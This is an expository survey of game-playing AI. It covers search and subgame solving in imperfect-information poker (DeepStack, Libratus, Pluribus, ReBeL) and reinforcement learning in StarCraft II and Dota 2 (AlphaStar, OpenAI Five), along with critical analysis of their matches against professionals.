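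Estimated values can also mislead search. Suppose player 1 holds the queen, looks one move ahead, and uses the equilibrium value of the position after a bet. If player 2 calls 2/3 of the time, betting the queen is worth −1, the same as checking. Always bluffing and never bluffing therefore look as good as bluffing a third of the time, yet either extreme has an exploitability of 1/3 of a chip. The estimate doesn't account for player 2's ability to call more often if player 1 bluffs more often. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), give an example from rock-paper-scissors and describe chess-style search as "fundamentally broken" in such games.

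A popular shortcut is to deal the unseen cards at random, search as though all the cards were visible, and average the results over many deals. This causes an error called strategy fusion, where the search lets a player act differently in situations the player cannot tell apart. In the bluffing game, such a search would have player 2 call every queen and fold to every ace. It would put player 2's expected result when facing a bet at −1/4 of a chip, when the true value is −1.

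Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, measured how badly this kind of search can do in Gin Rummy, a two-player game of drawing and discarding cards to form sets and runs. The search played against a fixed rule-based expert. The fair version dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulated game, or rollout. It won 10% of its games with 10 rollouts per move, 17% with 30, 21% with 60 and 26% with 120. A version that could see the hidden cards won 41% with 10 rollouts and 85% with 120.

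The gap of 59 percentage points is only an upper limit on how much knowing the cards helps a search, because seeing them also removes strategy fusion. The fair search was also weak, because it dealt the unseen cards with equal probability and ignored what the opponent's draws and discards had revealed. Access to the cards doesn't help every program. A reinforcement learner given the opponent's hand as an extra input won 24.7% of its games against the expert, compared with 25.5% without it.

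### Safe subgame solving

In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow from a given sequence of bets and public cards, for every combination of private cards the players might hold. A blueprint is a policy computed in advance for the whole game. Claudico's last-round method assumed that both players had followed the blueprint up to that point, used that assumption to calculate the probability of each combination of private cards, and then solved the subgame with those probabilities. This is called unsafe subgame solving, because an opponent can exploit it by departing from the blueprint earlier in the hand.

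Safe subgame solving also limits how much the opponent can win with each hand. In the bluffing game, suppose player 2's blueprint calls with c = 2/3. Betting is then worth −1 to player 1 with the queen and 5/3 with the ace. A new policy for player 2 must not raise either value:

queen: 1 − 3c ≤ −1, so c ≥ 2/3

ace: 1 + c ≤ 5/3, so c ≤ 2/3

Only c = 2/3 meets both limits, so the solver recovers the safe answer, which it could not find from the subgame alone. In practice, programs impose the limits by letting the opponent choose, at the start of the subgame, whether to play on or take a fixed payoff equal to the limit for the hand they hold. If a new policy gives some hand more than its limit, the opponent in the solver's calculation plays on with that hand, and the solver has to correct the policy.

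Burch and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced this method in 2014, mainly to save memory. It guarantees that the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but not that it is better. Suppose the blueprint calls 90% of bets, which is too many. Bluffing with the queen is then worth −1.7 and betting the ace is worth 1.9, and the two limits again allow only c = 0.9. But no sensible opponent would bluff for −1.7 when checking loses only 1. Brown and Sandholm's version, Reach subgame solving, therefore raises the queen's limit by the 0.7 chips that player 1 would give up by bluffing. Any c between 2/3 and 0.9 now meets both limits. A solver that looks for the policy furthest below both limits chooses 0.725, which cuts exploitability from 0.117 chips to 0.029.

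Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, compared the methods on poker games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. In each game, they applied subgame solving once, at the start of the final betting round.

| Exploitability, in mbb per hand | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
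| Large two-round game | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three-round game | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving gave the best result in the smallest game but made the policy nearly ten times worse in the next one. Safe solving reduced exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's in all three games.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, which researchers in Alberta and Prague built in 2016, has no blueprint at all. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a method they call continual re-solving. Before every action, the program solves the game from the current public situation onwards, uses the solution for that one action and throws it away. Between decisions it keeps only two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it holds each possible hand given how it has played. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what that hand can earn. DeepStack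 updates the lists as follows:

- After its own action, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the hands that were more likely to take that action. It copies the opponent's new limits from the solution it has just used.
- After new public cards, it removes hands that those cards make impossible and copies the limits that the last solution gave for those cards.
- After the opponent's action, it leaves both lists as they are.

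The opponent's bet changes nothing because the limits already cover every hand the opponent might hold, and the solver works out which of those hands would profit from playing on. DeepStack therefore does not need to interpret the bet. It also never rounds a bet to a preset size, the practice that lost Claudico so many chips.

Solving to the end of the hand is too slow in the early rounds, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round and then uses an estimate. Its neural networks take in the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and estimate a value for every hand that either player might hold. A single number would not be enough, for the reason shown above. The solver, a form of CFR, changes the ranges on each pass, so DeepStack runs the networks again each time.

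Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks without human games. They generated ten million random situations with four public cards on the table, solved them using more than 175 core-years of computing, and trained one network to predict the values. They then used that network to solve a million situations with three public cards, and trained a second network on the results. Limiting how far the program looks ahead cuts the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes in that search cuts it to about 10⁷, which a single graphics card could handle in under five seconds.

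They also proved a bound. If the networks' values are off by less than ε and the solver runs for T iterations, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof requires the solver to consider every legal bet, and the program that played the professionals considered only a few. The researchers could not calculate its exploitability. Local best response, a method that looks for profitable replies to a known policy, found no way to beat DeepStack, while it won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of three programs based on abstraction.

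### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon as a successor to Claudico. They computed its blueprint with a sampled form of CFR that usually skips actions with very bad results so far. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. It groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth.

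Libratus follows the blueprint closely only in the first two rounds. From the third round on, it solves subgames, treating every hand separately and using the blueprint's values as limits. If the opponent bets an amount missing from the current solution, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes that exact bet. It sets the limit for each of the opponent's hands at the value of the best bet the solution did include, so the opponent should gain nothing by choosing an unusual size. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving because it can happen again at every later bet in the hand. In a small poker game whose blueprint lacked one bet size, rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint left an exploitability of 1,465 mbb per hand, and safe nested solving reduced it to 119.

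The guarantee does not fully apply to Libratus. It uses estimates of the opponent's values instead of strict upper bounds, which made its play too cautious. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the final policy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available. Libratus also uses unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reaches the third round, because unsafe solving tended to work well there and needed less preparation.

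Subgame solving to the end of the hand took too much computation in the first two rounds, so Libratus still had to round some bets there. To address this, each evening during its match against professionals, Libratus picked three first-round bet sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed replies to them overnight on a supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning to the blueprint. Opponents who search for weak spots normally gain from a long match, but here their search also revealed what to fix. Libratus did not model the players' habits or exploit their mistakes, apart from a limited adjustment when opponents used one of the new sizes most of the time.

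Subgame solving contributed more to Libratus's strength than the blueprint did. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, while the full program won by 63 ± 28.

### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. With six players, neither equilibrium play nor CFR keeps the guarantee it has with two. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this difficulty with a game where each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many equilibria, and if each player picks a different one, their points will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that beat strong human players in practice.

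Pluribus combines a blueprint strategy with a search that stops before the end of the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) had introduced this search method for two players, using much less computation than DeepStack's. Where the search stops, it lets each player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand, rather than assigning the position a single value. The four strategies are the blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

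In the bluffing game, a search that stops after the bet needs to give player 2 only two strategies to choose from, always folding and always calling. If player 1 bluffs with probability b, player 1 averages b when player 2 folds and (1 − b)/2 when player 2 calls. Player 2 picks whichever is lower, so player 1 does best where the two are equal, at b = 1/3. The search finds the right bluffing rate because player 2 can respond, within the calculation, to too much or too little bluffing.

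Before acting, Pluribus also calculates how it would play every hand it might hold, including the one it has. Otherwise it might bet only with its best hands, and opponents would learn to fold when it bet.

Pluribus needed very little computing power because of its search. Computing its blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Pluribus played on two processors, while Libratus had used 100 during its match.

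### The matches and the opponents

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's result, in mbb per hand | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four specialists in the two-player game | 80,000 | −92 | Significant at 90%, not at 95% |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492, or +486 after adjusting for luck | ± 220, or ± 40 after adjustment (95% interval) |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
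| Pluribus, one copy at each table | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | +48 after adjusting for luck | Standard error 25 |
| Pluribus, five copies at each table | Two professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | +32 after adjusting for luck | Standard error 15 |

DeepStack's margin looks by far the largest, but its opponents were the weakest. The International Federation of Poker helped to recruit players who described themselves as professionals, but Brown and Sandholm object that they did not specialise in the two-player game. The players also had poor incentives. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the best three who finished won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so someone who fell far behind had little reason to continue. Only 11 of the 33 completed their hands. In Moravčík and colleagues' luck-adjusted results for each player, the 22 who stopped early lost about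 740 mbb per hand as a group, when folding every hand would have lost 750. Two of those who finished lost over 1,000.

The results against the better players are more informative. DeepStack won 394 mbb per hand from the 11 players who finished, and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of them, Martin Sturc, lost an estimated 70 ± 119, which is not statistically significant. The six finishers who did best lost 154 on average. That is still about three times what professionals consider sizeable, and choosing the six by their results can only understate DeepStack's advantage. The results support the claim that DeepStack beat professionals, but do not establish that it could beat the leading specialists.

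Libratus faced four such specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Brown and Sandholm report no margin of error, but their p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb, assuming the hands are independent. The players shared $200,000. Each received at least $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. The group therefore earned the same whether it won or lost, but each player could still earn more by playing better, and humans had beaten Claudico under a similar scheme in 2015.

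A stronger objection is that Libratus may have faced weaker players than Claudico did. Les and Kim played both programs. According to The Robot Report, Kim won 70,491 chips against Claudico and Les lost 80,482, so together they roughly broke even. Li and Polk, who won 529,033 and 213,671, did not play Libratus. But results over 20,000 hands are too noisy to rank players reliably, and before the 2015 match Polk had ranked Kim second in the world, behind only himself. Libratus also beat all four of its opponents individually, and its victory remains the clearest of these results.

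The statistical evidence for Pluribus is weaker. All 13 opponents at the mixed tables had won more than a million dollars at poker, and they split $50,000 according to their results. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown said that Pluribus's margin was about what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players. But the reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test, which Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack, would give about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

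At a table of six, a program can also profit from one bad player without being better than the others. Brown and Sandholm had given this as a reason for testing Libratus with only two players. Their other experiment with Pluribus largely avoids the problem, since Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. The copies could not deliberately cooperate because they had no information about who the other players were. Pluribus won with a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. Together, the two results make luck an unlikely explanation, but the size of Pluribus's advantage remains uncertain.

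### Public belief states, ReBeL and Student of Games

None of these programs learned to play by reinforcement learning in the usual sense. DeepStack's networks learned from solutions to randomly generated poker situations, and Libratus and Pluribus relied on CFR and abstraction. Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero combined search with learning from self-play. Doing the same for poker required a substitute for the board position, one whose value a network could learn.

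A public belief state serves that purpose. It consists of everything both players can see, together with the probability of each private hand, given the policies that both players are following. DeepStack's networks already took in this kind of information. In the bluffing game, the state after a bet is the bet itself plus q, the probability that player 1 holds the queen. Folding gives player 1 one chip, and calling gives 2(1 − q) − 2q on average, so with best play the state is worth

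V(q) = min(1, 2 − 4q)

to player 1. Unlike the value of betting a particular card, this is a fixed function that a network can learn. A search that uses it takes into account that more bluffing raises q, and it finds the bluffing rate of 1/3 with a single step of lookahead. The price is that the search now has to choose probabilities for all of a player's possible hands at once, where a chess program chooses one move.

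ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020, learns such values by self-play. From a public belief state, it solves a subgame of limited depth, using its current network to estimate the values of the states at the subgame's edge. The value it computes for the starting state becomes a training example for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of the edge states and repeats the process. As the network improves, the solutions it learns from improve too. In a game without hidden information, the probabilities are unnecessary and ReBeL becomes an algorithm much like AlphaZero.

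Player 2 cannot work out how often to call from V(q) alone, because at q = 1/4 calling and folding are worth the same. Safe subgame solving addressed this problem. ReBeL handles it by stopping its solver at a random iteration and playing the policy from that iteration. Any one of these policies may be exploitable, but the opponent cannot tell which one is in use, and their average approaches equilibrium.

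Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, used one algorithm to play both perfect-information games (chess and Go) and hidden-information games (two-player no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives pursue a player whose location is mostly hidden). It combines self-play with DeepStack's kind of re-solving, and it builds its search tree gradually by adding the lines of play that look most relevant. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best existing Scotland Yard program. It also played chess and Go well, but its generality left it weaker than AlphaZero at both.

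### The cost of more hidden hands

All these methods need a probability or a value for each hand a player might hold. This is manageable in hold'em because there are only 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible two-card hands. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that a program cannot save work by considering only its own hand, because the opponent in its calculation would then effectively know that hand. The search has to cover every hand that fits what both players have seen.

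The number of such possibilities can grow exponentially with the length of a game. In Stratego, each player may start with any of about 10³³ arrangements, too many for a program to list, let alone store a value for each. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, therefore uses a different kind of search.

Kubíček and Lisý keep the standard kind of search but shrink the game it works on. Their system, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from records of play, much as DeepMind's MuZero did for chess and Go. Given both players' situations and actions, the model predicts their next situations, the reward and whether the game has ended. LAMIR also learns to group similar information sets, so that each public situation has only a fixed number of groups per player. It can then search with CFR during play, without access to the rules. The groups resemble the buckets of early poker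 programs, but LAMIR learns them from play.

In small games, when the model had enough capacity, LAMIR's policies were less exploitable than those of Regularized Nash Dynamics, a learning method without search trained alongside it. In larger games, where some public situations are consistent with more than 10¹⁸ hidden states, LAMIR won up to 80% of games against the same method. These results show that search can still help when a program cannot list the hidden states, but they do not compare LAMIR with another search method. LAMIR also requires a game without chance events, so it cannot play poker or any other game that begins with a random deal.

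## StarCraft II and Dota 2 as tests of long episodes and large action spaces

A poker program can search through the hands its opponent might hold because there are only 1,326 of them. In a real-time strategy game, the hidden information is the position, health and purpose of dozens of units, and no program can list the possibilities. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI each tried to master such a game without search, using a neural network to compute the policy. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2.

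In StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the other's buildings. Players see only the areas near their own units, so they have to send units out to scout. A scouting unit isn't gathering resources or fighting, so players give up that work in exchange for information, which they cannot do in hold'em.

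Calderone, Keet and colleagues (*StarCraft II*, 2017) released software that connects learning programs to the game. They considered the game harder than most earlier tests because it combines several interacting players, a partly hidden map, hundreds of units to control, a large state that must be read from raw input, and decisions whose effects may appear only thousands of steps later. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, cites an estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states for games of this kind. OpenAI (2018) listed similar difficulties for Dota 2 and hoped that a program able to handle them would be useful outside games.

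### Choosing among thousands of actions

The number of possible actions depends on how the developers define an action. OpenAI Five picks a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and up to three details: one of four frames on which to act, one of 189 units, and one of 81 nearby points. With at most 30 main actions, this makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Most make no sense at a given moment. In the program's two most important games, Berner and colleagues counted an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. The network has separate outputs for the main action and for each detail, a few hundred in all, so it does not score every combination.

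StarCraft players can also give an order to any group of their units, and each additional unit doubles the number of possible groups. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's January announcement of the program, puts the average at about 10²⁶ legal actions per step. AlphaStar builds an action one part at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it:

P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(units | type, delay) × P(target | type, delay, units)

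The delay is how long AlphaStar will wait before it next observes the game, and every term also depends on what it has observed so far. Language models also generate text autoregressively, one word after another. The method lets AlphaStar choose a target that suits both the order and the units carrying it out, but it does not determine which actions are good.

### Crediting one action among 20,000

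A policy gradient method makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. In Dota 2 the result may come 20,000 decisions later, and nearly all of those decisions affected it too. OpenAI trained its program to maximise a discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Berner and colleagues convert this into game time, with T = 0.133 seconds per step:

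horizon H = T / (1 − γ)

In a 2018 training run, OpenAI started with a discount factor of γ = 0.998, which gives a horizon of 67 seconds. At the first step of a match, a win 20,000 steps later has a weight of 0.998²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, too small to influence anything. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a later value of 1 − 1/6300, which extends the horizon to 14 minutes and raises the weight of the same win to about 4%.

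A longer horizon also lets more unrelated events into the sum. To reduce this noise, the network has a second output, V, which predicts the discounted reward still to come. After each step, the training algorithm calculates how much better or worse things went than V predicted:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

The algorithm judges an action by the values of δ over the next few seconds, with weights that shrink by about 5% per step. If a hero wanders off and leaves the team badly placed for a fight, V drops within seconds, and the algorithm makes that move less likely without waiting half an hour for the defeat. V learns from later rewards and predictions, so what the program learns about winning positions gradually spreads to earlier parts of the game.

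Berner and colleagues tested whether the long horizon helped. They started with a skilled version of the program that had been trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting version, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. DeepMind did not discount rewards when it trained AlphaStar to win, so the program received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss however long the game took.

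### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI used an existing policy gradient method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO keeps each update small. Once an action has become about 20% more or less likely than it was when the program played the game, the training objective stops rewarding further change in that direction. A separate copy of the same 159-million-parameter network controls each of the five heroes. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory of 4,096 numbers from one step to the next.

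A win is a rare signal, so OpenAI also rewarded events that players regard as progress, which is known as reward shaping. A win earned 5 points, destroying an enemy barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death cost 1. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from the kill already earned so much. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward, so that the two teams could not both profit from an event. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play, since heroes grow much stronger and late events would otherwise have dominated training. A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how much the heroes shared:

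hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

OpenAI began with a low τ, which gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting, and raised it to 1 later.

Reward shaping builds the developers' knowledge of the game into the training, and the shaped reward isn't the same as winning. A team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The researchers think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. In a small experiment that rewarded only wins and losses, the program learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a simple hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. The program could therefore learn to play without shaping, but the experiment was too small to show whether it could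 have become a champion that way.

The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer faced. OpenAI also varied the conditions of the games, including the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Roshan killed early versions of the program so reliably that they might have learned never to approach it. Giving it random amounts of health, sometimes very little, allowed the program to discover that killing it was worthwhile.

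By April 2019, the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2. Updating the network had taken about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. These updates made up only about 30% of the cost of training, because running the games and choosing the actions in them took more. After the final matches, OpenAI wrote that the fundamental improvement it had needed was scale. It had expected to need new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which plans at several levels of detail. OpenAI also used the same training system to control a robot hand, which is relevant to the later question of transfer.

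### Surgery

Dota 2's publisher, Valve, changes the game's rules regularly, and OpenAI kept adding observations, actions and parameters to its program. Restarting training after every change would have been far too expensive. The team developed a set of techniques it called surgery, which fit a trained network to a changed game or a new design without loss of skill. If a layer of the network computes y = Wx and the program gains new inputs x′, the enlarged layer computes

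y = Wx + W′x′, with W′ = 0 at first

The network therefore plays exactly as before, and training moves W′ away from zero if the new inputs are useful. New actions needed more care. When OpenAI first let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero immediately, the network used the option badly, and its whole team began to adapt to games full of such mistakes. OpenAI learned to introduce a new action in a small share of games and increase the share gradually.

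The team performed over twenty surgeries in ten months and moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its most important match. To measure how surgery had affected the network's skill, the researchers trained a new network from scratch in the final version of the game. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computing, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the original. Surgery saved time while the project was changing, but the original network stopped improving at a lower level of skill than the new one.

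### From amateurs to OG

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally. According to OpenAI's August 2018 results, it lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games lasting 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to eight times as much training.

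Two games are little evidence of how a program copes with unusual play, so from 18 to 21 April OpenAI let anyone play against it online, in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. The program's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had begun. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. However, most of the opponents were much weaker than OG, so the win rate is a poor measure of the program's worst weaknesses.

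### AlphaStar and the problem of going in circles

AlphaStar started by imitating human players because some strategies are hard to discover through trial and error. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. It does worse at first if it builds aircraft, and random actions will almost never produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. DeepMind first trained its networks to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of the rankings. Imitation alone made the program better than 84% of ranked players.

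Reinforcement learning then took over, but it kept the program close to human play. AlphaStar paid a penalty when its probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network, and in some games it earned extra reward for following an opening taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect with one race on one map. The full method reached a rating of 1,540 and imitation alone 936. Without human data the program reached only 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent. (Language models that write StarCraft programs, the subject of a later section, bring in human knowledge by a different route.)

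Self-play can cycle through strategies, as it did in the small bluffing game. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) attributed such cycles to forgetting, in which a program that keeps improving against its latest version may lose the ability to beat older ones. This is more likely in StarCraft because its units counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors. An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the program against an even mixture of all its earlier versions. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture approaches an equilibrium, much as the average policy does in CFR. But the program soon beats most of its earlier versions nearly every time and learns little from playing them again.

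DeepMind therefore chose opponents according to how difficult they were. A learning program A meets a stored opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / sum over all stored opponents C of f(P[A beats C])

The usual choice, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, selects harder opponents more often, and a larger p strengthens this effect. Suppose A beats three stored opponents 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, A meets them in 0.2%, 24% and 76% of its games, instead of a third each. A therefore often plays against a rare strategy that beats it, whereas it would seldom meet that strategy in an even mixture of hundreds of opponents. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength, giving 12%, 65% and 23% in the same example.

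The stored opponents came from a league of twelve programs that trained at the same time:

- Three **main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players, chosen by the formula. The other 15% went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Three **main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. After beating all three more than 70% of the time, or running out of time, an exploiter stored a copy of itself in the league and started again from the imitating network.
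- Six **league exploiters** looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They sometimes started again as well.

An exploiter did not need to play well against everyone, because its purpose was to expose the main agents' weaknesses so they could be fixed. Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 stored players. DeepMind found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

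In the smaller experiments, main agents that trained only with each other and their past versions reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play did surprisingly well on average strength, at 1,519, but its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept playing old versions. The exploiters clearly helped, but programs for other games have succeeded without a league. OpenAI Five beat the world champions after training only against itself and its past versions, and a program for the simpler real-time strategy game Generals.io later reached top play.

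### AlphaStar against people

DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar had won all ten games it played the previous month against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map. TLO normally plays Zerg, but MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players. DeepMind used a different agent from among the best in its league for each game, so the professionals could not learn one opponent's habits over a match.

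The later trial on Battle.net, Blizzard's online ladder, was a much better test. AlphaStar played all three races under anonymous accounts, on four maps, against opponents the ladder selected. Each final version played 30 games.

| Race | Rating | League | Expected wins against a player with TLO's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | Grandmaster | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | Grandmaster | 31% |
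| Zerg | 5,835 | Grandmaster | 19% |

Grandmaster is the highest league, and Vinyals and colleagues place AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. The last column is calculated from the ladder's win-probability formula and TLO's rating of 6,334, which the researchers calculated from 200 of his games. AlphaStar therefore reached the level of professionals in its best race, but the results do not show that it could beat the best of them. By the same formula, a rating from 30 games has a standard error of at least 130 points. AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts, so opponents could not prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not measure how easily people could exploit it through repeated play.

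### The dispute over fair conditions

A program that beats people in a real-time game may win simply because it sees more or acts faster and more precisely. Both teams changed their systems in response to this concern.

| | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | AlphaStar, January 2019 announcement | AlphaStar, ladder trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | About 16,000 values | A list of units | A list of units, with less detail outside the camera |
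| View | Everything the team can see, at once | Everything its units can see, at once | A camera it has to move |
| Delay | 217 ms on average | 350 ms on average | About 110 ms, plus chosen waits averaging 370 ms |
| Action limit | 7.5 per second for each hero | Looser than in the ladder trial | 22 per five seconds |
| Game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | One race, one map | Three races, four maps |

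DeepMind at first argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, because it averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. But averages are a poor measure of speed in a battle that lasts a few seconds. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AlphaStar also saw every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. DeepMind trained a new version that used a camera and found it almost as strong within the league. In an exhibition game, MaNa beat a prototype of that version that had trained for only seven days.

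For the ladder trial, DeepMind added the camera and a stricter limit on actions. AlphaStar then averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, depending on the race, while its opponents averaged 234 to 317 and had higher peaks. TLO said the new conditions felt very fair, but he had advised the team and was an author of the paper. The limit still restricted only the number of actions, not their accuracy, and AlphaStar could select any group of units anywhere on the map. Its input also listed details that people must infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of visible enemies. In the smaller experiments, a stricter limit and a looser one each made AlphaStar considerably weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the extra speed under the looser limit led it to practise small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

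OpenAI's early Dota 2 program reacted to events in about 82 milliseconds, whereas people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see in simple laboratory tests. Greg Brockman, one of the program's developers, explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) that it looked at every fourth frame, so it noticed an event 1.5 frames late on average and could respond one frame later. OpenAI slowed its reactions to about 200 milliseconds before the August 2018 match. The company said it had seen no change in how the program played, and that the program's strength came from teamwork more than reflexes.

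OpenAI Five also received its information as numbers instead of pixels, a decision that GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* called somewhat controversial. The program had the health, position and items of every visible unit at each step, while a person has to click through the map and menus to find them. OpenAI replied that it wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing every frame would have multiplied the cost of training. It meant to give the program only information that people could also obtain, but the list of changes that Berner and colleagues published includes the removal of "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, between the win early that month and the two losses.

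The rules also differed from normal Dota 2. Until the same date, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the constant supply of healing items let the program develop its style of continuous attack. OpenAI switched to the normal single courier less than a week before the two losses, but did not attribute the losses to the change. When the program beat OG, fixed scripts still controlled the courier, bought the items and chose which abilities to improve.

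The small pool of heroes was the most important restriction. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried 25 heroes for several weeks, the program's play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players, and the team went back to the smaller pool. The restriction also helped the program choose its heroes, which teams do in turn before a match. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. OpenAI had the network estimate its chance of winning for each pair and worked backwards to find the best choice at every turn. After OG's first pick, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, too many for this method, and professionals would have benefited from their experience with the other hundred heroes.

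### How people won

After OpenAI Five's win in August 2018, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported the view that nobody could beat it mechanically, and that a team would have to use items, abilities and the hidden parts of the map in unexpected ways. The program's two losses later that month were consistent with this view. OpenAI attributes the win by the team paiN to strategic pushes, and WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* noted that the program spent too long around Roshan and put wards, the items that reveal parts of the map, in strange places.

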